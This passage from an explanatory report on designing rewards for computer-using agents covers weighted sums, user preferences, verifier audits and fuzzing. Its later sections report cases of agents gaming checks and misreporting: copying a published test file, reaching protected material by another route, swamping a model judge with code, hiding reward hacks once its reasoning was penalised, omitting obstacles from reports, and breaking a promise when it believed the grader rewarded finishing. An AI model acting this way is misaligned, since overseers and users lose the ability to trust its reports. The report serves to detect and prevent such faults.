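Here α is the weight on the secondary reward, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1. C therefore stays above A and D. The rule also keeps a difference between A and D, which a gate would erase, but that difference comes from D's speed, not from the harm A did. PAPO then subtracts the group's average from the results, which preserves their order but can change their signs. In this group, C ends up at about −0.08.

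On mathematics problems, PAPO averaged 59.9% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for GRPO with summed rewards and 50.9% for GDPO, and kept more answers within the length limit. On tool-calling tasks, PAPO reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for GRPO, with the same number of calls. Yuan and colleagues did not test GUI agents, where the verifier's mistakes would affect the primary reward that PAPO protects.

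### Budgets, and several agents instead of one

A hard budget limits a quantity and applies no penalty within the limit. With a budget of two questions, B keeps its full speed score of 0.787, so the agent has no reason to guess the printer to avoid losing 0.036. C exceeds the budget. If the reward for exceeding it is 0, training discourages C as strongly as D, which is harsh because C bought the right cartridge. Refusing the third question and letting the agent continue, as Zhang and colleagues did in their tests, avoids this. A budget on questions doesn't cover A's subscription, which needs a separate limit, and setting that limit to zero makes it a gate.

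Budgets can also select behaviour that no price would. Suppose three possible agents differ in how much they ask:

| Agent | Attention cost per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 units | 80% |
| Asks a little | 2 units | 84% |
| Asks a lot | 4 units | 95% |

With a weighted sum, the agent that asks a lot scores highest when the penalty per unit is below 0.0375, and the agent that never asks scores highest when it is above 0.0375. The middle agent never scores highest, even though a user who will tolerate at most 2 units per task would want it. A limit of 2 units per task does select that agent.

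The designer could instead keep all three agents and let users choose. Each is on the Pareto frontier, which means no other available agent is better on one measure without being worse on the other. The designer then doesn't have to set the penalty per unit before knowing who the user is, but has to train and test more agents. It would take less work to train a single agent that is told the penalty with each task, as already suggested for questions. If a question counts as 1.2 units, this agent should ask it when the answer would raise the chance of success by more than 1.2 percentage points at a penalty of 0.01 per unit, or by more than 12 percentage points at a penalty of 0.10.

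### PPP, a weighted sum with simulated users

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on adding user experience to a completion reward. Its method, PPP, sums rewards for productivity, proactivity and personalization. The agents used software tools for coding and research tasks and did not operate a screen.

| Reward | Adds | Subtracts |
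|---|---|---|
| Productivity | The task score, from 0 to 1 | Nothing |
| Proactivity | 0.05 if every question takes little effort to answer | 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one |
| Personalization | 0.05 if the agent fully follows the user's stated preference | An amount set for each preference, often 0.1 or 0.5 per violation |

Sun and colleagues first had a language model make the requests vague, which shortened the average coding request from 194 words to 11. A second model, GPT-5-Nano, played the user and could consult the original request. A question is low-effort if the original request contains the answer, medium-effort if the user has to think and then say "I don't know", and high-effort if the user would have to look something up or inspect the code. The penalty for one high-effort question is half the reward for a complete success. By comparison,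 the largest possible penalty for a question under the attention-cost formula is 0.09 at a price of 0.03.

Each simulated user has one of 20 preferences, 12 for training and 8 for testing only. Some resemble what real people want, such as short questions, one question at a time, multiple-choice questions or no questions at all. Others, such as questions in capital letters or with a joke, mainly test whether the agent can follow an unfamiliar instruction.

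The effort categories do not cover whether the agent needed to ask. C's user has already answered four of the questions, so answering them again takes little effort, and C would earn the same proactivity bonus as B. B and C would receive different rewards only if the user preferred fewer questions.

### What training on completion alone did

Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model with all three rewards and with some of them removed. The table shows the change from the untrained model, in points. The effort score is the share of sessions that required little effort from the user. The preference score is the share of sessions in which the agent followed the user's preference, counting only those in which it asked something.

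| Rewards used | Coding: task | Coding: effort | Coding: preferences | Research: task | Research: effort | Research: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | +17.67 | +31.85 | +20.19 | +8.43 | +10.09 | +12.09 |
| Task and preferences | +14.76 | −5.95 | +25.14 | +4.80 | +7.19 | +12.42 |
| Task and effort | +16.89 | +43.45 | −21.82 | +8.40 | +9.82 | −9.28 |
| Task only | +18.18 | −1.25 | −11.64 | +7.25 | +2.00 | −16.55 |

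**Training on completion alone raised task scores by 18.18 points on coding and 7.25 on research, but lowered adherence to user preferences by 11.64 and 16.55 points.** The untrained model followed preferences fairly well, and adherence fell because the reward did not count it. When the researchers left out the personalization reward, adherence to one preference, that the agent write its questions in JSON format, fell from nearly 100% to about 30%.

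Adding the two extra rewards did little harm to task performance. With all three rewards, the task score was half a point lower on coding than with the task reward alone, and more than a point higher on research. Rewarding only one aspect of the user's experience was riskier. The model trained with only the task and effort rewards had the best effort score on coding but the worst adherence to preferences.

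A preliminary test supports using both bonuses and penalties. With neither, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, and 51% were good. With penalties alone, it asked 0.81, and 90% were good. With both, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good. The small bonus seems to have kept the agent from becoming too reluctant to ask.

### What clipping the total does

Sun and colleagues also limit the total reward. In the formula as they print it, the advantage is

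Aᵢ = (clip(Rᵢ, 0, 1) − mean of the group's R) ÷ standard deviation of the group's R

The clip sets any total below 0 to 0 and any total above 1 to 1. It applies only to the attempt's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation still use the original totals.

If success is scored as 1 or 0, the clip cancels much of the effect of the extra terms. A success with both bonuses earns 1.10, which the clip cuts to 1, so a bonus on a success counts only where it offsets a penalty. A failure with one high-effort question earns −0.5, which the clip raises to 0, the same score as a failure with ten such questions. Penalties on successes and bonuses on failures still change the reward. In the ink cartridge example, A, B and C would all score 1 if the user had no preference about questions, just as they did under the order-list check.

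The unclipped mean causes another problem. Suppose four attempts succeed, three with both bonuses and one with none. Their totals are 1.10, 1.10, 1.10 and 1, with a mean of 1.075 and a standard deviation of about 0.043. The clip sets each attempt's own reward to 1, so all four get an advantage of −1.73, and training discourages four successes. If the program clips every reward before calculating the mean, all four advantages are zero, so training no longer discourages the successes but gets no signal about the bonuses.

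Clipping affects the coding results less because their task score gives partial credit. The agent names the functions in a program that need changing, and its score depends on how many it finds and how many of its answers are right. Many totals therefore fall between 0 and 1, where bonuses and penalties both count. The research score is all or nothing, and the gains in effort and preferences were smaller there. This is consistent with the effect of clipping, although the two kinds of task differ in many other ways. A designer with a binary outcome check should leave the total unclipped or set limits wide enough for every term to count.

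### PPP with real programmers

To test whether training with simulated users helps real users, Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience. The participants worked with the PPP agent, the untrained model or GPT-5 on 100 coding tasks, without knowing which one they were using.

| Agent | Average overall rating | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.45 | 70% |
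| PPP | 3.75 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |

PPP's rating rose by 0.30 while the share of problems resolved hardly changed, so the improvement probably came from how the agent dealt with people. PPP also nearly matched GPT-5's rating despite resolving far fewer problems. Participants thought the agent asked about the right number of questions in 79% of PPP's sessions.

The results from simulation only partly held with real users. High-effort questions had been rare in training, but participants reported more of them from PPP than from the other agents. Some complained that the agent asked generic or excessive questions and went in circles when they could not supply a detail. A simulated user that has the full request can easily answer many questions that a person would have to think about. The participants could also read the full problem description, so someone with only a vague idea of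 the fault might have found the questions even harder.

### BAO and the price of involving the user

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of weighted sums in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*. They tried subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward each time the agent involved the user. Raising the penalty reduced involvement but also lowered task success, because the agent explored less.

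The method, BAO, first trains the agent on examples of good habits, such as keeping track of what it has learned, revising a failed guess, and planning how to use its remaining turns. Reinforcement learning then adds a small penalty for involving the user twice in a row and another for failing before using all the turns. BAO therefore still penalizes taking up the user's time, but only when the agent comes back without having gathered anything new.

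The researchers compared BAO with UserRL, an earlier training method, on three text games. The agent had to work out a hidden mathematical function, a secret object or the twist in a story. The table gives results for models with 4 billion parameters.

| Game | Solved within two answers: UserRL | Solved within two answers: BAO | Actions involving the user: UserRL | Actions involving the user: BAO |
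|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 41.0% | 53.5% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| Object | 51.2% | 65.9% | 42.5% | 18.7% |
| Story | 5.6% | 11.3% | 76.2% | 29.2% |

BAO was better on both measures in all three games, so it improved the trade-off rather than just moving along it. But some trade-off remained. In the function game, a tenfold increase in the penalty for returning to the user lowered user involvement from 24.2% to 20.6% of actions, but also lowered eventual success from 73.1% to 66.7%. A designer could choose a policy from this small set of agents.

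PPP and BAO measure different burdens on the user. In BAO's games, involving the user means submitting an answer for them to check. Clarifying questions count as exploring the environment and carry no penalty, whereas PPP penalizes the effort of answering them. A GUI agent's user would feel both burdens. PPP's penalties depend on the question, while the sum that Yao and colleagues rejected penalizes every contact equally. Their result is therefore good evidence against a flat penalty, but weaker evidence against weighted sums in general.

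### Whose preferences the reward should use

The weights so far are for a hypothetical typical user. The survey by Hu and colleagues lists user-specific preferences among the things that evidence from the software does not resolve.

One source of information is the user's own history. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two months of phone records from 91 people to build a test in which instructions leave out a preference that the records reveal. Qwen3-VL got 26.7% of steps right with complete instructions and 20.6% with vague ones. A memory that groups similar past tasks raised the second figure to 24.0%. Similarly, an agent could learn from earlier orders which printer the user has, so it wouldn't need to ask.

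Records are a poorer guide to when the user wants to hear from the agent. Lyu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.1 could suggest tasks unprompted. In 100 situations where the user needed no help, it made a suggestion 62% of the time with recent records and 49% with the new memory. New users have no history to learn from, and collecting one reduces their privacy. Past choices also don't show how much a person would have minded a question.

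Users sometimes want the agent to reach the same result by different routes. For *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected two versions of 151 phone tasks. Annotators played a privacy-first user, who refuses optional permissions, turns off tracking or logs out afterwards, and a utility-first user, who accepts the defaults to finish sooner. Their method, TIPO, trains the agent on pairs of trajectories instead of a summed reward. It gives more weight to the steps where the two users differ, and none to the blank steps that pad the shorter trajectory.

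TIPO scored 46.2 out of 100 for behaving as the given user would, compared with 31.9 for DPO, a standard way of training on such pairs. The share of steps that matched the recorded trajectory stayed at about 65%. The agent behaved clearly differently for the two users in two-thirds of tasks. Real people's preferences are less clear-cut than those of these two roles, but the experiment shows that an agent can learn to adapt how it does a task to the user without becoming worse at the task.

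A speed bonus would hurt users who put privacy first. Suppose the private route takes 14 steps and the direct one takes 9. With a decay rate of 0.02, the direct route scores 0.08 more. If 30% of users value the private route at 0.20 and the rest at nothing, its average value is 0.06. Because this is less than 0.08, a reward based on the average trains the agent to take the direct route for everyone, and each user who values the private route loses 0.12 (0.20 − 0.08).

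### When the same agent works better for some users

Agents can perform better for some users than for others, even when the users want the same thing. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) gave six phone agents the same kinds of task on behalf of ten simulated users, whose apps contained different posts, songs and messages. Average success ranged from 43.8% for the worst-served user to 53.1% for the best-served. The agents completed about half of the tasks on average, but no agent completed more than 26% of the task types for all ten users.

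Imitation training widened the difference between these two measures for one model. Its overall success rate rose from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of task types it completed for every user fell from 22.5% to 20.0%, a decline that the overall rate alone would not show.

Park and colleagues then trained this model with RePAIR, which forms groups of four attempts, two for each of two users. It rewards intermediate goals on screens whose content depends on the user, and normalises the reward for each goal across the four attempts. If both attempts for one user reach a goal and both for the other miss it, the successful behaviour gets a positive advantage. For users who were not in the training data, overall success rose to 64.5% and success for every user to 27.5%. Training with eight users instead of one raised success by 8.6 to 9.7 points.

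These users differed in what was on their screens, not in how they valued speed or questions, so personal weights would not fix that kind of unfairness. A single default reward did not prevent it either.

### One default or personal weights

A single default set of weights works from a new user's first task and requires no personal data. It is also easier to test, because everyone gets an agent trained for the same balance. Weights inferred from a user's behaviour can be wrong, for instance when someone approves prompts out of fatigue.

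However, no default can suit people who want opposite things. Even Zhang and colleagues' budget of three questions leaves users better or worse off depending on how much they value their attention. A designer who chooses one number for everyone favours one group, usually without telling the other.

It is better to set default weights that users can change and keep the same gates for everyone. Speed, questions and optional privacy steps are matters of taste, so users can reasonably choose how much weight to give each. That choice should not extend to unrequested payments and deletions, and the agent should not infer permission for them from a user's habits. PPP suggests that an agent can follow settings like these if it receives them with the task, since training also improved its agent's adherence to the eight preferences left out of training.

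Personal weights make rewards harder to compare. A score of 0.75 reflects different service for a user who hates questions than for one who welcomes them. Designers who use personal weights should therefore report completion, questions and side effects separately for each group of users, and check the worst-served group as well as the average.

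## Testing what the agent has learned to optimise

A combined reward can rank the four ink-cartridge attempts correctly and still train a bad agent, because training produces attempts that the designer never considered. Five tests help to catch this. Before training, the designer checks the verifier against human labels and then tests it on failures constructed to look like successes. During training, the designer tracks measures that the reward leaves out and reads the highest-scoring trajectories. The last test is a trial with users.

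### Audit the verifier against people's labels

In an audit, people label a sample of trajectories as successes or failures without seeing the verifier's verdicts, and the designer then calculates how often the verifier accepts failures and how often it rejects successes. The trajectories should come from running the agent, as it is before training, on the training tasks.

A small test sample can miss serious faults in a verifier. If the verifier accepts none of 100 labelled failures, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, about one in five groups of eight failures would include at least one that earns a reward. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 labelled failures, all correctly rejected.

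Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, use a measure that combines the two error rates:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J is the gap between the average reward for real successes and for real failures. If the errors are random, theory predicts that the agent learns more slowly as J falls, learns nothing at 0, and gets worse below 0. The Universal Verifier's error rates on the 106 externally labelled attempts give a J of 0.61. Two verifiers with the same J can still produce different training results. In one of the reviewed experiments, with J at 0.3, a code model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. It scored 20.8 with no errors.

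An audit can also locate the faulty tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled 16 programs per task from an untrained code model and counted those that passed the task's three or so original tests but failed a set of about a hundred extra ones. Training later tended to reward more wrong answers on the tasks with more of these programs (rank correlation 0.80). A similar audit for a GUI agent would run the untrained agent several times on each task and compare the usual verifier's results with those of a slower one that opens the software.

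The slower verifier also needs checking. In Zhang's main experiment, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests, but only about 48% of them were confirmed to be wrong.

An audit measures agreement with the labelling rule, so it can't reveal a fault in the rule. If the labellers only look for the cartridge, they will pass attempt A even though it includes a subscription. The results also go out of date as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They recommend measuring error rates on the agent's own attempts at the start and end of training.

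### Attack the verifier before training

The untrained agent may never produce the failures that would fool the verifier, so the designer has to construct some. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this with fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many awkward inputs. Ray's system takes a task with a known answer, creates several altered versions of the answer, and records whether each is still correct. It then runs every version through two verifiers, one deliberately faulty and one stricter. If only the faulty verifier accepts a version, that suggests it is missing a check.

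The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of wrong answers to maths problems, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict verifiers accepted none of them. Ray planted the faults and generated the kinds of wrong answer that expose them, so these rates are not estimates of how often real verifiers fail.

The tool calls are closest to a GUI agent's work, since they included sending an email and scheduling an event. Ray added checks one at a time:

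| What the verifier requires | Wrong tool calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The required fields are present | 437 |
| The tool is also the right one | 374 |
| The values are also right | 187 |
| There are also no unexpected fields | 124 |
| There are also no duplicate fields | 62 |
| There is also no text around the call | 0 |

Checking the values removed the most errors. A script that confirms an order exists without reading what was ordered has the same weakness.

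Ray also ran a simple search that kept and varied the answers that earned the most reward. On the maths problems, the faulty verifier gave an average reward of 0.97, although only 15% of the answers were correct. With the strict verifier, the average reward was 0.76 and 76% of the answers were correct, so a designer who compared only the rewards would have chosen the faulty verifier.

In a separate experiment that tried answers at random against the faulty verifiers, a wrong answer earned a reward within four attempts in every trial on maths and tool calls. The pool of answers already contained these wrong answers, though, and a real agent would have to produce one itself.

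The constructed set should include correct attempts too. Ray ran an existing validator on 80 wrong tool calls and it accepted none, but only because it could not read any of them, so it would also have rejected correct calls in the same format. *Gaia2* (2026), which tests agents in simulated applications that change while the agent works, starts from correct actions and alters them in ways known to keep them correct or make them wrong. It then checks that the verifier's verdict changes only when it should.

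For the ink cartridge, a small set might look like this:

| Constructed attempt | Right verdict | Order-list check |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, in an account that already lists last month's order for the same cartridge | Fail | Pass |
| Leave the cartridge in the shopping cart and report that it is on its way | Fail | Fail |
| Order the cartridge twice | Fail | Pass |
| Order it and then cancel | Fail | Pass, if cancelled orders stay in the list |
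| Order it with a monthly subscription | Fail | Pass |
| Reorder it from the list of past purchases instead of searching | Pass | Pass |

The check wrongly passes up to four of the five failures. It would work much better if it required exactly one new, active order and no new subscription. Doing nothing is an especially easy attack to try, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) marks down a published benchmark because an agent that does nothing can pass part of it.

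Each repair needs its own test. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which presents a set of long coding tasks, turned every successful attack into a new check and ran it on both the attack and the reference solutions. This confirms that the repair blocks the attack without rejecting good work.

Even after designers block one shortcut, the agent may find another. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) repaired a coding task by blocking a command that an agent had used to read protected material. Repeating the command failed, but a second copy of the material was still on the machine, and an agent read it in one of seven fresh attempts. A GUI agent that can no longer pass by opening an old order's confirmation page might likewise open the confirmation email. Designers should therefore test each repair with new attempts by a capable agent.

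Fuzzing finds only the kinds of fault that someone thought to construct, and it can't show in advance which of those faults the agent will discover in training.

### Track measures that the reward leaves out

During training, the designer needs a second, more trustworthy measure of success that does not affect the reward. People or a slower verifier can provide it by labelling a sample of the agent's latest attempts.

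Gupta and Joshi describe several patterns that appear when reward is compared with true success. In a plateau, the reward keeps rising but true success stalls. In a divergence, the reward rises while true success falls. In a collapse, the agent loses most of its ability to do the task.

The kind of verifier error affects which pattern appears more than the error's frequency does. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one reviewed experiment, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a maths model's final score only from about 76% to 72%, though a different model collapsed when 30% were flipped. Exploitable errors, which the agent can learn to trigger, do far more damage. When researchers made a verifier accept any answer containing the word "python", the model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. A similar error triggered by the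 word "Certainly" made accuracy plateau at 64.3%.

In these experiments, the damage depended on the extra reward the trigger earns multiplied by how often the model produces it at the start. Suppose the cartridge agent succeeds honestly in 40% of attempts, while opening last month's confirmation always passes, so the extra reward is 0.6. If the agent opens the old page in 5% of early attempts, the product is 0.03. If it does so once in a thousand attempts, the product is 0.0006, and the habit may not take hold in a short training run. A more capable agent gains less from the trick but may be more likely to find it.

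Further training does not always make a reward fault worse. In Zhang's experiment, the weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new tasks was almost the same as with the larger set of tests. Wrongly rewarded programs were no more common after 400 steps of training than at the start. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so the result is weak evidence that the same would hold for a stronger agent on long tasks.

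Nearly all the training experiments that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used Qwen models, and most concerned maths. They found no training studies of verifiers for agents. The closest evidence from GUI agents is the GSAR experiment, in which agents trained with an inaccurate judge earned high rewards but completed fewer tasks afterwards.

The designer should also track the parts of the user's experience that the reward omits or measures badly. For a GUI agent, these include whether it makes unrequested changes, whether it asks for confirmation before consequential actions, and whether its final report is accurate. Step counts are more informative when successful and failed tasks are counted separately, since one count can fall while the other rises.

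Questions need a similar split, between tasks that lack a detail only the user knows and tasks that don't. Suppose half the tasks lack such a detail. One agent asks a question in exactly those tasks, and another asks in a random half of all tasks. Both average 0.5 questions per task, but the second agent fails to ask in about half of the tasks where it needs to.

A tracked measure stops being independent once the designer uses it to choose between versions of the agent. A trusted model judge can also fail. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to fool the judge used in training and also fooled the one that researchers were using as the trusted measure. Some of the labels should therefore come from people. Even with good labels, tracking can only show changes in what someone chose to measure.

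### Read the trajectories that score highest

Reading an agent's attempts can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure. Gaia2's developers trained an agent using their verifier as the reward, with a language model judging part of each action. On search tasks that required only one state-changing action, the agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The developers stopped this by adding a general check on the style of what the agent wrote. Anyone reading a few of the attempts scored as successful would have quickly noticed the code, even though the rewards alone would have suggested that the agent was improving.

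Designers using GRPO should first read the attempts with the highest advantages, not just the highest rewards. This puts a failed attempt near the top of the list if it was the only one accepted in its group. If 5% of these high-advantage attempts contain a particular exploit, reading 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If only 1% contain it, the same chance requires reading about 300. Reviewers should judge each attempt before they see its score, because the Universal Verifier's annotators often changed their minds after reading the verifier's reasons.

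Luo and colleagues used language models to review 3,810 passing attempts from five sets of agent tasks, mostly coding. They call a pass unearned if the agent did not do what the task was meant to test. They count an unearned pass as a violation only if the record shows how the agent bypassed the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade.

In one violation, an agent downloaded the published version of the test file it was supposed to write and copied details from it. Another agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the task required an existing one. The verifier passed both attempts, but there was no sign that the second agent was trying to deceive it.

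The distinction helps designers choose a repair. They need to block access to the published answer to stop the agent copying the file, and make the check stricter to catch the misplaced tests. But training reinforces both behaviours, so the reward needs fixing whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

The results also show why reading has to continue as models improve. On one set of coding tasks, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6-Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The runs differed in their access to the internet and to the projects' histories, so these figures don't show that the newest models are inherently more honest.

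Software can reduce how much people have to read. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, uses simple rules to flag suspicious attempts and then a language model to discard false alarms. The model's instructions include a warning that most flagged attempts are innocent. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking in programming, gives an example of a false alarm in which a Gemini model deleted the test file in six cases. Its solution was correct every time, and it had probably learned to tidy up after itself. Language models were good at identifying reward hacking on EvilGenie's clear-cut problems, although there were only 12 examples of it.

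People reading a record of an agent's attempt can easily overlook steps the agent should have taken but didn't. For example, if the agent guessed the right printer, the attempt looks efficient, and a reader may not notice that the agent should have asked the user. Readers who rely on the agent's written reasoning can also miss exploits that the agent does not mention.

### Penalties on visible signs of discomfort

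Three findings from 2026 suggest that penalising an agent whenever the user complains, undoes an action, takes over or gives a low rating can teach it to hide problems. None of the findings is specific to GUI agents, so they are a reason for caution but don't show how large the effect would be in that setting.

The most direct evidence comes from a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with it became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not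 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks increased as much as those features did, the number that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking.

A user's complaint, like an admission in the model's reasoning, is evidence of a problem. If the reward penalises complaints, the agent can avoid the penalty by preventing the problem or by hiding it from the user. In attempt A, the agent could untick the subscription or omit it from the final report, and omitting it takes less work. A model has less control over complaints than over its reasoning, because it writes the reasoning itself and can only influence what a user says, but a GUI agent still has a lot of influence over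 what its user knows.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions.

OpenAI has not shown that a reward for pleasing users caused the omissions. But a penalty on visible discomfort would encourage them, because a user who doesn't know about an obstacle can't complain about it. An agent may get an annoyed reply for saying "I couldn't find the cartridge" and thanks for saying "All done". The designer should penalise omissions directly, even if the user seems happy, and should never reduce the agent's reward because a user reacted badly to an honest report of bad news.

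The third finding concerns what a model learns about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave the models a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

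| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding tasks where the documents described the grader and the users as preferring different styles. Later versions used the grader's preferred style more often. The models had not been through safety training, so a released model might behave differently.

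An agent like this could learn which signs of discomfort the grader counts and avoid only those. For example, it might avoid actions that users would undo, but ignore a user who types "never mind" and finishes the task alone. Adding more signs to the penalty would not solve the problem, because the agent could learn the longer list.

One check is to run the same tasks with and without a visible feedback button. If the agent unticks the subscription only when the button is there, it is responding to the grader. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such comparisons as tests and change their behaviour.

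These findings suggest penalising the causes of discomfort, such as unrequested changes, needless questions and false reports, and tracking complaints, undos and takeovers outside the reward. An agent can game penalties on the causes too, but the designer can check for most of the causes in the software or the conversation without relying on the user to react.

### Try the agent with users

A trial with users tests the designer's assumptions about what people want, which the other four tests mostly rely on. For example, PPP's simulated users gave little indication of the demanding questions that real programmers later reported.

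A user trial can compare an agent trained with the full reward to one trained on completion alone. Each participant should be randomly assigned one of the agents, without knowing which, and make requests in their own words. The trial can use test accounts and pretend money so that mistakes do no real damage. Participants should include people who resemble the eventual users, not just the developers' colleagues.

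The designer should ask participants for ratings when the agent reports back and again after they have inspected the result. The designer should also compare what participants believe happened with the software's records. If a problem takes time to appear, as with a subscription, the designer can show participants the next month's bill or contact them later.

Trials need to be fairly large to detect modest improvements. If ratings typically vary by about one point between sessions, reliably detecting a gain as small as PPP's 0.30 points takes about 175 sessions for each agent, with a different person in each. If every participant tries both agents, fewer sessions may be enough.

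A short trial can miss rare harm. If the agent makes a wrong payment once in 200 sessions, a trial of 100 sessions has about a 39% chance of including at least one. Constructed failures and large numbers of simulated attempts are better suited to finding such errors. A short trial also provides little evidence about user habits that develop over months, such as approving every prompt without reading it.

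### From symptom to fault

The same symptom can have several causes. For each symptom, the table gives a likely fault in the reward and a check that can help confirm it.

| Symptom | Likely fault in the reward | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts suddenly become shorter | The speed bonus pays for skipping steps that the verifier ignores, or the agent has found a shortcut past the verifier | Read the shortest successes and inspect the final state for missing work and side effects |
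| The agent stops asking questions | The charge is too high, GRPO is magnifying a small charge, or one guess is usually right in training | Test it on tasks with a missing detail, varying the correct answer |
| The agent asks more questions on easy tasks | Questions are free, or a penalty for undone actions makes asking safer than acting | Count questions whose answers the agent already had or could look up |
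| Failed attempts run to the step limit | The penalty for failure shrinks as the attempt gets longer | Add waits to an honest early stop and see whether its reward rises |
| The agent confidently reports unfinished work as done | The verifier or rater relies on the agent's own account | Hide the account, score the attempt again, and compare the report with the software |
| The reward rises while labelled success stalls or falls | The verifier has an exploitable false positive | Label the latest attempts with the highest advantages, then attack the verifier again |
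| Strange text or code appears in the agent's entries | A model judge accepts content that confuses it | Give the judge wrong answers padded with similar text |
| Complaints fall but unrequested changes do not | The reward penalises signs of discomfort instead of its causes | Ask users what they think the agent did and compare their answers with the records |
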